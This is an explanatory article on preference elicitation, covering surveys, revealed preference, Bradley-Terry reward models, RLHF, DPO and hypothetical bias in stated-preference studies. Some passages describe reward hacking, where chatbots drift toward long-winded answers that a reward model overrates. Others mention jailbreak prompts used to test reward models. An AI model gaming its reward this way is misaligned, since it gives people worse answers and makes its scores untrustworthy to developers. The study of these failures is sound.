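# Preference elicitation: how surveys, interactive questions and observed behaviour reveal what people want, and how AI reward models use them

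## What preference elicitation measures and what a reward model needs

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want by asking them, offering them choices or watching what they do. Economists use it to value things that have no market price, such as clean air, and designers of recommendation software use it to decide what to show next. AI developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer. They collect people's judgements of sample answers and fit a *reward model* to them, which is a second model that scores any answer by predicting how people would judge it. They then train the chatbot to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

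*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A participant asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking the latest sources (answer A). Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018 (answer B). The participant preferred answer A.

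### Preferences and the evidence for them

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. *Utility* is a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. If a person prefers A to B, utilities of 2 for A and 1 for B fit that preference, and so do 20 and 3, because a ranking alone does not determine how far apart the numbers are. Researchers cannot observe preferences or utilities directly, so they must infer them from what people say and do.

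Another user reads the same two answers. An interviewer asks which chatbot she would pay for, and she names the one that gave answer A. Her reply is evidence of a *stated preference*, which researchers infer from what a person says she would choose. If she then buys a subscription, they have evidence of a *revealed preference*, which they infer from a choice she actually made. The purchase is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. She may have bought the chatbot she likes less because her employer pays for that one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert summarizes the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 objection as the claim that choice and preference are different things.

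She may also copy answer A into an email, or rephrase her question after reading B. These actions are *implicit feedback*, which comes from ordinary use rather than from asking her about either answer. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, includes engagement time, scrolling and clicks in this category and describes them as cheap to collect but noisy. *Paradata* are records of how she answered when asked: the four seconds she took, the path of her mouse and the words she looked at.

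Much of the human data behind reward models comes from annotators, whom developers or their contractors pay to judge AI outputs. An annotator's click on "A is better" is closer to a stated preference than to a real choice, because in an ordinary labelling job she earns the same whichever answer she picks and has no use for either. She may also be applying the developer's instructions, which can run to many pages, rather than her own taste. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own taste.

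### From choices to utilities

People choose inconsistently. The same person may pick A today and B tomorrow, and two people who read the same answers may disagree. A *random utility model* allows for this by adding a random error to each utility. The person picks A when

u_A + error_A > u_B + error_B

and therefore whenever the difference between the two errors is too small to overturn the gap u_A − u_B. The chance of choosing A depends on that gap alone, and the shape of the errors settles how quickly the chance rises as the gap grows. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 for psychophysics, the study of how people perceive such things as weight and brightness. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) credits him with errors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the errors are independent and follow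 the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, the result is the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose researchers show the two answers about South Africa to many people and three in four choose A. With 0.75 on the left-hand side, exp(−(u_A − u_B)) must equal 1/3, so the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An even split gives a gap of zero, and if nine in ten choose A, the gap is about 2.2.

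The gaps add up, so the model is easy to test. If people choose A over B three times in four, and B over a third answer C three times in four, then A scores 2.2 higher than C and should win nine of ten comparisons against it. Circular preferences break this rule, and Lambert warns that people can have them when the options are complex.

Only the gap between the two utilities is meaningful, since adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. The gap depends on how carefully people answer as well as on their opinions. If a random half of the same people had clicked without reading, A would have won 62.5% of the comparisons and the gap would have been 0.5, although nobody's opinion of the answers had changed.

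### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, which a designer conventionally has to specify. The modern alternative infers the objective from comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to continuous control, the steering of moving bodies, in a paper that later authors often cite as the founding paper of RLHF. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues used it for OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred the resulting models to much larger ones guided only by a prompt.

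The standard pipeline starts from a language model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers. The model produces two or more answers to each prompt, and developers ask annotators which is better. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Anthropic's early annotators used an 8-point scale that allowed no tie, whereas an early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let visitors declare one. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the reply to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the annotator felt. But *HelpSteer3*, a public collection of 40,000 comparisons, keeps a score from −3 to 3. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of NVIDIA models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some of them synthetic.

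Next the developers fit the reward model. They take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Then they adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, using the model's scores in place of utilities. The penalty for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). If the model scores A and B equally, the penalty is 0.69 for either choice. Raising A's score to 1.1 above B's reduces the penalty to 0.29 when an annotator chose A, but increases it to 1.39 when an annotator chose B. With three choices of A for every choice of B, the total penalty is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, as in the calculation by hand.

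A typical record, however, holds one prompt, two answers and one label, so the reward model has to combine many records using features that their answers share. The South African pair is not much help by itself, because the preferred answer had the right name but was also longer and more cautious. Only other pairs, in which correctness, length and caution vary separately, can show which of these qualities people were rewarding.

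In the last step the developers train the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The early large systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(chatbot, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the chatbot may drift towards answers unlike any that annotators saw, where the reward model's errors are largest. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated answers that earn high scores from a reward model and low ones from people. Good accuracy on a held-out set of old comparisons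 gives no guarantee against this, since the optimisation goes looking for the places where the scores are too high. A reward model therefore needs judgements of the sort of answer the chatbot is coming to give, and a single round of collection cannot supply them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a continuing process, in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

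### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes from the same comparisons to a tuned chatbot without a separate reward model. The derivation begins with the quantity above. For any reward r, the chatbot that maximises it has a known form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r/τ) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = τ × ln(new probability / old probability) + τ × ln Z. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. The resulting formula expresses the annotator's choice in terms of probabilities that the chatbot itself assigns, and developers can fit it directly to the comparisons by ordinary supervised training.

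In the running case, with τ at 1, a three-to-one split in favour of A means that tuning should make the chatbot three times as likely to give A relative to B as it was before. With τ at one half, the factor is nine. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, but it still assumes that one number per answer, together with the Bradley-Terry curve, describes how people choose. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or that assumption is doubtful.

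### The place of human preferences in current training

As of 2026, developers use human-preference reward models alongside two other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, they use verifiable rewards, which a program can check, for instance by running a test. A program could also check the name of South Africa's president, but it could hardly check whether the reader welcomed the advice to look it up. Liu and colleagues consider RLHF still necessary for that kind of quality. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained an open model in eight stages, with RLHF last because its reward is the most open to gaming. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the team commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the training.

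The other source is AI judgement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) still uses human comparisons, but to train a generative reward model, a language model that works as a judge. It argues that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry scorers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional scorer with the model being trained, which grades answers against written rubrics, with a minimal set of human annotations. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, made 125,000 of the pairs for its DPO stage without any comparison of the answers. They labelled a large model's answer "chosen" and a small model's "rejected", as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains.

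The large commercial developers disclose less, but they evidently still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the texts used in reinforcement learning. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes workers who help through "preference selection".

### Kinds of evidence

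Evidence of preference differs in how much the researcher controls it and what the person has at stake. A researcher who asks questions can choose the options, but people with no opinion may answer anyway. People have a reason to answer carefully and truthfully when their answers have real consequences, but these cost money to arrange and are impossible for some questions. Choosing each question based on earlier answers may reduce the number needed, but an early error can lead to poorly chosen questions later.

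| Evidence | Does someone ask? | Does the answer have consequences for the person? | Does the question adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about a hypothetical choice | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Experiment with real goods or money | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Interactive questioning | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Clicks, edits and other use of a product | No | Yes, mostly small ones | No question to adapt |
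| Response time, gaze, mouse movement | No, a device records them during a task | As in the task | As in the task |
| Annotator's comparison of two answers | Yes | Rarely | Usually not |

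## What can be inferred from choices in theory

### Consistent choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on what people buy, without claims about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, she reveals a preference for X over Y. Samuelson's condition for consistency is that she never buys Y when she could have afforded X. Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

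Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for coffee and cake. In week 1, coffee costs $1 and cake costs $2, and she buys 2 coffees and 4 cakes. In week 2, coffee costs $2 and cake costs $1, and she buys 4 coffees and 2 cakes. She spends all $10 each week, but at that week's prices the other week's basket would have cost only $8. Each week she turned down the other basket even though it would have left her with $2, so no fixed ranking in which more is better fits both purchases.

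A shopper can satisfy the weak axiom on every pair of baskets and still go round in a circle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that such circles are the only obstacle. If a finite list of purchases contains no circle in which a rejected basket would have left her with change, then some utility function that rises with every good makes each purchase the best she could afford. To find one, look for a utility U for each basket and a positive number λ for each week (the worth of an extra dollar that week) such that, for every two weeks i and j,

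U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at week i's prices − cost of basket i at week i's prices)

For the coffee and cake, the bracket is −2 in both directions, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

When suitable numbers exist, many different sets of them fit the choices. The test detects only inconsistency, so a shopper who picks up decaf by mistake every week passes it, and her purchases appear to show a taste for decaf. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes revealed preference as often an acceptable approximation, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

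### The unit of utility

Real annotators contradict themselves too often to pass an exact test of consistency, so reward modelling starts from a random utility model, which adds random error to each option's utility. Only gaps in utility affect the choices, so Liu and colleagues advise developers to fix the zero point by convention or to read the scores only as comparisons. The unit is also arbitrary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed errors, a gap of 1 with errors of typical size 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 with errors of typical size 10. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the size of the error in advance, so an annotator with a weak preference who reads carefully looks the same as one with a strong preference who clicks carelessly.

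This matters because people differ a good deal in the size of their errors. If everyone made errors of the same size on every question, it would matter no more than the choice between feet and metres. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was on each of the 31,854 trials. The rate at which choices became more reliable as this gap grew varied sixfold from person to person.

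Xing writes the log-odds of a choice, which in the Bradley-Terry model equal the utility gap, as

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the gap between the two answers that the person would see after full reflection, β is how much attention she gives to it, and η is a habit such as favouring the answer on the left. If η is zero, an even split can mean that the two answers are about equally good (Δ near zero) or that hardly anyone noticed a large difference (β near zero), as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. More labels of the same kind measure the total more precisely but don't separate these explanations. Even if researchers know β, they need roughly four times as many labels to establish which answer is better when β is half as large.

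Additional questions can fix the unit of utility. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* adds judgements of whether each answer, taken alone, clears two set thresholds. An answer's two pass rates determine its average utility and the spread around that average. Response times also give some information about the size of the difference in utility between two options.

What can be inferred also depends on which options are compared. If annotators compare poems only with other poems, their choices don't put the poems' scores on the same scale as those of other texts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes this limitation for both its own method and Bradley-Terry. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options cannot show whether the options' utilities are correlated, for instance because the same people like both, though choices among three options can.

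### Wants and errors

People make systematic errors as well as random ones, such as careless clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could work out both what a person wants and how she errs. They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They describe her by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, a rule that turns those wants into actions and contains all her skill and biases. The observer sees only the actions the planner produces from the reward function.

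Suppose a user always picks the correct answer. She may want correct answers and choose well, want wrong answers and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and click from habit. All three explanations predict the same clicks, so observing more of them can't show which is right. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a model of how a person chooses actions based on what they want.

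Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest does not help here. Putting a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants wrong answers and chooses badly" is about as simple as the sensible account. The habit account may well be simpler than either, because it needs only a description of the behaviour. A sensible account has to specify how far each bias moves each choice, such as how strongly the last digits of someone's social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they affect it less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the habit account is simpler with qualitative arguments and present it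 as a conjecture. Even if that conjecture is false, the reversed account is a problem, because an AI system that adopted the reversed wants would work against the person.

Fairly modest assumptions rule out the absurd accounts of people's choices. Assuming that people pick the option they prefer more often than not rules out the account in which they want the opposite of what they choose, and it lets one person's repeated choices reveal her ranking. Researchers can also model a specific error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with a bias such as excessive discounting of the future. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds, in three test domains, that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's wants than rational behaviour does, because it changes more when those wants change. This gain depends on a precise and correct model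 of the irrationality, which nobody has for annotators.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that they cannot be derived from the behaviour, and call them normative. Plausible assumptions can still fail in cases that matter. If a developer assumes that readers usually choose the better answer, but most of them pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, she will record their error as a preference. To discover this, she needs other evidence, such as what the same readers choose after a fact-check.

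Economists who study household decisions reached a similar position. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's actions, from *normative preferences*, which represent that person's actual interests. They expect the two to diverge when people choose passively, when the choice is complex, when they have little experience of it, when marketers influence them, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Retirement saving is a standard example. Many workers keep their employer's default, whether that is joining the pension plan or staying out, so enrolment alone is poor evidence of which option serves their interests. Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including choices that people had to make actively, choices by experienced or well-informed people,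 and what people report wanting. At least two of the conditions they list, complexity and inexperience, apply to an annotator who compares two long medical answers outside her field.

### Reward models fitted to mixed populations

A reward model combines the choices of many people, usually without any record of who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions she followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by their average win rate against all the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each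 option any score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B wins | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C wins | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority of annotators prefer A to each of its rivals, but the reward model ranks B first. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its observed win rates. With C's score set to zero, this requires scores of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model then predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of the annotators chose A over B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

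The result also depends on how often the developers showed each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as it can to the observed ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the example, if B were compared with C less than a third as often as A was compared with each of them, A would come first, even if nobody's opinion changed.

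Whether B deserves first place depends on how much people care. B has the higher average utility if the majority find A only slightly better while the minority detest A, but A has the higher average if the majority care a great deal and the minority hardly at all. The rankings are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context. In their example, a college-advice chatbot has users who mostly come from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. However, the reward model does recover the order of average utilities if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

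Annotators who understood the procedure could also exploit it. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the sums would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and ranked answers by the low end of the spread. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness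 fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Uneven attention can produce the same reversal even when everyone agrees. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better answer wins most comparisons in each pair. But only the difference between B and C is easy to see, so B beats C 88% of the time, while A beats each of them about 60% of the time. B's win rates add up to more than A's, so the model ranks B above A.

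Xing also checked whether one set of scores could explain 15,001 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The excess weakened when he counted each tie as half a win, and mixing different voters and prompts could cause it as easily as inattention. The excess is also small, so a single score per model summarises those votes fairly well.

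### Recovering what single comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from "better or worse" labels, even for a single person. Such labels omit the size of each improvement. One candidate model may correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt while another improves the style on two. Each improvement counts as one win, so the second model leads two to one, even if the person cares more about the medical correction. Whitfill and Slocum also asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The amounts therefore contain information that the choices lack, but the annotators did not actually pay, and the test does not establish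 that the amounts measure value.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when users differ in their preferences, nobody can learn the ranking of options by average utility without some information about the annotators. The problem arises even with two options and two types of user. Suppose 70% of users favour A by 1, in Bradley-Terry units, and 30% favour B by 3. A wins 53% of the comparisons, although B's average utility is 0.2 higher. A would also win 53% if every user favoured it by just over 0.1, so the win rate alone cannot show which option has the higher average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies an exception: if the choice probability rises linearly with the utility gap, the average win rate depends only on the average gap.

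Asking the same user again distinguishes the two populations, because a user would repeat her earlier choice about 70% of the time in the divided one and about 50% in the uniform one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that, to rank by average utility, the number of repeats per user and task must grow with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected, and that this many is enough. Detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a fixed number of extra repeats, whereas averaging the usual estimate for each user takes about a hundred times as many. One of the paper's methods stops at random and needs only a constant number of repeats on average. Existing data contain far too few repeats; an early Chatbot Arena release, for example, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users,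 an average of fewer than three each.

Some disagreement comes from the form of the question. When answers split evenly, each person may be wavering, two camps may firmly disagree, or nobody may have a preference but everyone had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same annotators again measures how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting them abstain shows how many have no preference. A developer needs both measurements to decide whether to average the answers, personalise the chatbot or ask a better question. The researchers have so far tested their method only on synthetic data.

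Repeating a question is informative only if the user judges afresh each time, and a user who remembers her last click may just repeat it. Aiyer and Shao also assume that the size of the random error is known and the same for every user. Without that assumption, someone who picks A nine times in ten may strongly prefer it, or may prefer it only slightly but read carefully.

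## Surveys that ask people what they would choose

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for a better answer, using a method that economists had developed for goods without a market price. The first known survey of this kind, called a stated-preference study, dates from 1963. By 2011 there were at least 7,500, according to *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016). Most use one of two methods. *Contingent valuation* asks people whether they would accept a particular change at a particular price. A *discrete choice experiment* asks them to choose among options that differ in several features, usually including the price.

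### Contingent valuation

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could work out their losses from the smaller catch and the price of fish. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound also cared about it, and nothing they bought or did showed how much. Economists call what these people lost *passive use value*. The State of Alaska funded a survey to measure it, and Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported the results to the state's Attorney General in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*.

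The same team describes the method in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003). They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using six focus groups, a round of trial interviews and four pilot surveys of 720 people in all. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households. They spent almost half of the 40-minute interview explaining the damage, a programme to prevent another such spill, and how the household would pay. The main question was whether respondents would vote for the programme if it cost their household a stated amount in a single tax payment. Interviewers then asked respondents the reasons for their vote, and later let them change it.

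When two designs seemed equally sound, the team chose the one likely to give the lower value. They showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a vote against. They also considered having people pay through higher oil prices, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable, and respondents might have reacted to that instead of to the programme.

Different households heard different prices, between $10 and $120, and chance decided which. The share who vote yes at a given price therefore estimates the share of all households to whom the programme is worth at least that much. Suppose a city asks residents whether they would pay a one-off tax for staff to check the facts in its public chatbot's answers, and gets these results:

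| One-off tax | $5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for it | 73% | 62% | 38% | 8% |

Support falls through 50% about halfway between $10 and $20, so the median willingness to pay is about $15. Researchers usually fit a curve to all the answers instead of reading between two of them. These figures lie on the curve

log-odds of voting for = 1.5 − 0.1 × price

This is a random utility model, in which the service adds 1.5 units to the typical resident's utility and each dollar of tax subtracts 0.1. The gain and loss are equal at a tax of 1.5/0.1, or $15. Mean willingness to pay is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the residents who value the service most would pay above the highest price in the survey.

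In the Exxon Valdez study, the median answer was about $31 per household, or nearly $3 billion nationwide. Jerry Hausman and colleagues later estimated the loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound at only $4 million, so almost the entire claim depended on whether survey answers could measure value.

A yes/no answer shows only whether a household would pay one particular price, so a survey needs many households to estimate the median amount they would pay. Some researchers therefore ask a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. This narrows the margin of error considerably, but Carson and colleagues warn that it also lowers the estimate, because respondents no longer have the same reason to answer the second question truthfully.

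### The NOAA panel

Consultants for Exxon collected evidence that contingent valuation could not measure passive use value. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that writes the rules for assessing such damage, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to decide whether it could. The panel concluded that surveys that followed strict guidelines could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point. It wanted surveyors to interview people in person, frame questions as a vote on a tax, and ask about willingness to pay rather than the compensation people would demand, which respondents tend to set unrealistically high.

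The panel also took the criticisms seriously. It pointed out that nobody can check a survey's estimate of passive use value against the true figure, so the answers should at least be consistent with one another (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*). In one study it cited, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. The questionnaire had described the smaller number as much less than 1% of all the birds and the larger as about 2%, so respondents may have regarded both as tiny. By 2016, Johnston and colleagues thought research had largely established that surveys can detect differences in the size of a good.

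Another worry was that answers that look reasonable individually can be absurd when added together. A household that would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill could also be asked to pay to prevent hundreds of other kinds of damage, and the total might exceed its income. Few early surveys forcefully reminded people what else they could do with the money.

The panel also wanted respondents to be able to decline to vote. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* and found that the extra option changed neither the distribution of votes for and against nor the estimated willingness to pay. According to Johnston and colleagues, later studies with yes/no questions suggest that this is because people who would decline to vote say "no" when they have to answer. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers has no equivalent of "no". Without a "no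 preference" button, she has to favour one answer even if she is undecided, so these results give no reason to leave the button out.

### Discrete choice experiments

A discrete choice experiment describes each option by its *attributes*, such as accuracy and price, and gives each attribute one of a few *levels*. The respondent picks the option she likes best from a *choice set*, then usually does the same for several more sets with other combinations of levels. The method grew out of *conjoint analysis*, which market researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s to measure how much each feature of a product contributes to its appeal. In 1986 the economist Daniel McFadden showed how to analyse conjoint choices with random utility models.

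Here is one choice set from an imaginary study of chatbot subscriptions:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Free version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Wait for an answer | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Monthly price | $20 | $8 | $0 |

The simplest model gives each option a utility that is a weighted sum of its levels. Suppose the weights, or *coefficients*, that best fit everybody's choices are −0.20 for each wrong answer, −0.04 for each second of waiting and −0.10 for each dollar. The utilities are −3.2 for Plan 1 and −2.2 for both Plan 2 and the free version. With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the *multinomial logit* model, in which an option's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(utility). It predicts that 16% of people will take Plan 1, 42% Plan 2 and 42% the free version.

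Willingness to pay is the ratio of two coefficients. One fewer wrong answer per hundred raises utility by 0.20, and an extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.10, so the typical respondent would pay 0.20/0.10, or $2 a month, for that improvement. By the same calculation, a wait one second shorter is worth 40 cents a month.

The ratio does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. If careless reading halves every coefficient in the example, the choices look more random, but an avoided error is still worth $2. This holds only if carelessness shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion, and the evidence on that is mixed. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz in which harder choices changed some coefficients more than others, and a later study in which difficulty left the estimated values unchanged. A dollar also usually matters less to a rich respondent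 than to a poor one, so two people who would both pay $2 may not benefit equally.

The designer has to choose which combinations to show, because three levels of accuracy, two of waiting time and three of price make 18 possible plans and 153 pairs, too many for one person to compare. A good selection varies the attributes independently. If every accurate plan were also slow and expensive, the answers could not show which of the three features people had responded to. Johnston and colleagues advise designers to allow for interactions as well, since a user may mind waiting less when the answer is more likely to be right. They also warn against choosing combinations for statistical efficiency alone. The most informative combinations tend to be hard for people to judge, and some respondents cope by ignoring attributes or using a rule of thumb.

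The multinomial logit model assumes that the relative popularity of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. In practice, a near-copy of Plan 2 would take most of its customers from Plan 2, but the model predicts that it would take them from all the existing options, including the free version, in proportion to their popularity. Researchers often relax this assumption by letting the coefficients differ from person to person.

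Developers of reward models seldom have this control over the comparisons, because a chatbot's answers differ in several qualities at once, as in the South African pair. A developer could borrow the economists' design by editing answers so that correctness, length and caution vary separately. The coefficients would then show how many extra words people tolerate in exchange for a correction, or how much a caveat reduces an answer's appeal. Some qualities are hard to separate, as an essay's argument and tone may be. For goods that respondents do not think of as a list of features, Johnston and colleagues recommend contingent valuation, which treats the change as a whole.

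The free version in the table lets the respondent reject both paid plans, and so shows whether she would buy either. Researchers don't learn this if they ask only for a ranking of the plans, which is one reason Johnston and colleagues advise against using rankings to estimate money values. Similarly, when an annotator clicks on the better of two answers, researchers don't learn whether she thinks both are useless.

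### Hypothetical bias

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. Researchers usually measure it by offering the same good to two similar groups, only one of which has to pay, and dividing the average stated amount by the average amount paid, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

Two early experiments that Arrow and colleagues discuss show that the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay can arise in different ways. In Norway, people said how much they would pay to join an environmental organisation, and when some of them later had the chance, they paid significantly less. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to actually donate. More people agreed when the donation was hypothetical,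 but the sums they named were about the same size as the real donations, so most of the exaggeration was in the number of people who agreed.

In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies with 58 estimates of the ratio of stated to actual values, and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies with 83 estimates. It found a mean ratio of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35, so the typical overstatement was about a third. The ratios ran from 0.76 to 25, and a handful of very high ones raised the mean.

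The two reviews also differ in which data they included. In the working paper that preceded their article, Murphy and colleagues (2003) rechecked List and Gallet's data and found 16 entries that they judged to be coding errors, though correcting these did not change the main conclusions. Two ratios, 28.2 and 25.8, had a larger effect. Both came from a 1987 study that asked about compensation instead of payment, and that used an open question for the hypothetical amounts but an auction for the real ones. The ratios therefore mix hypothetical bias with the effect of changing the procedure. Without them, List and Gallet's finding that questions about compensation produce more bias than questions about payment disappeared. Murphy and colleagues therefore limited their own collection to studies of willingness to pay that measured hypothetical and real amounts in the same way.

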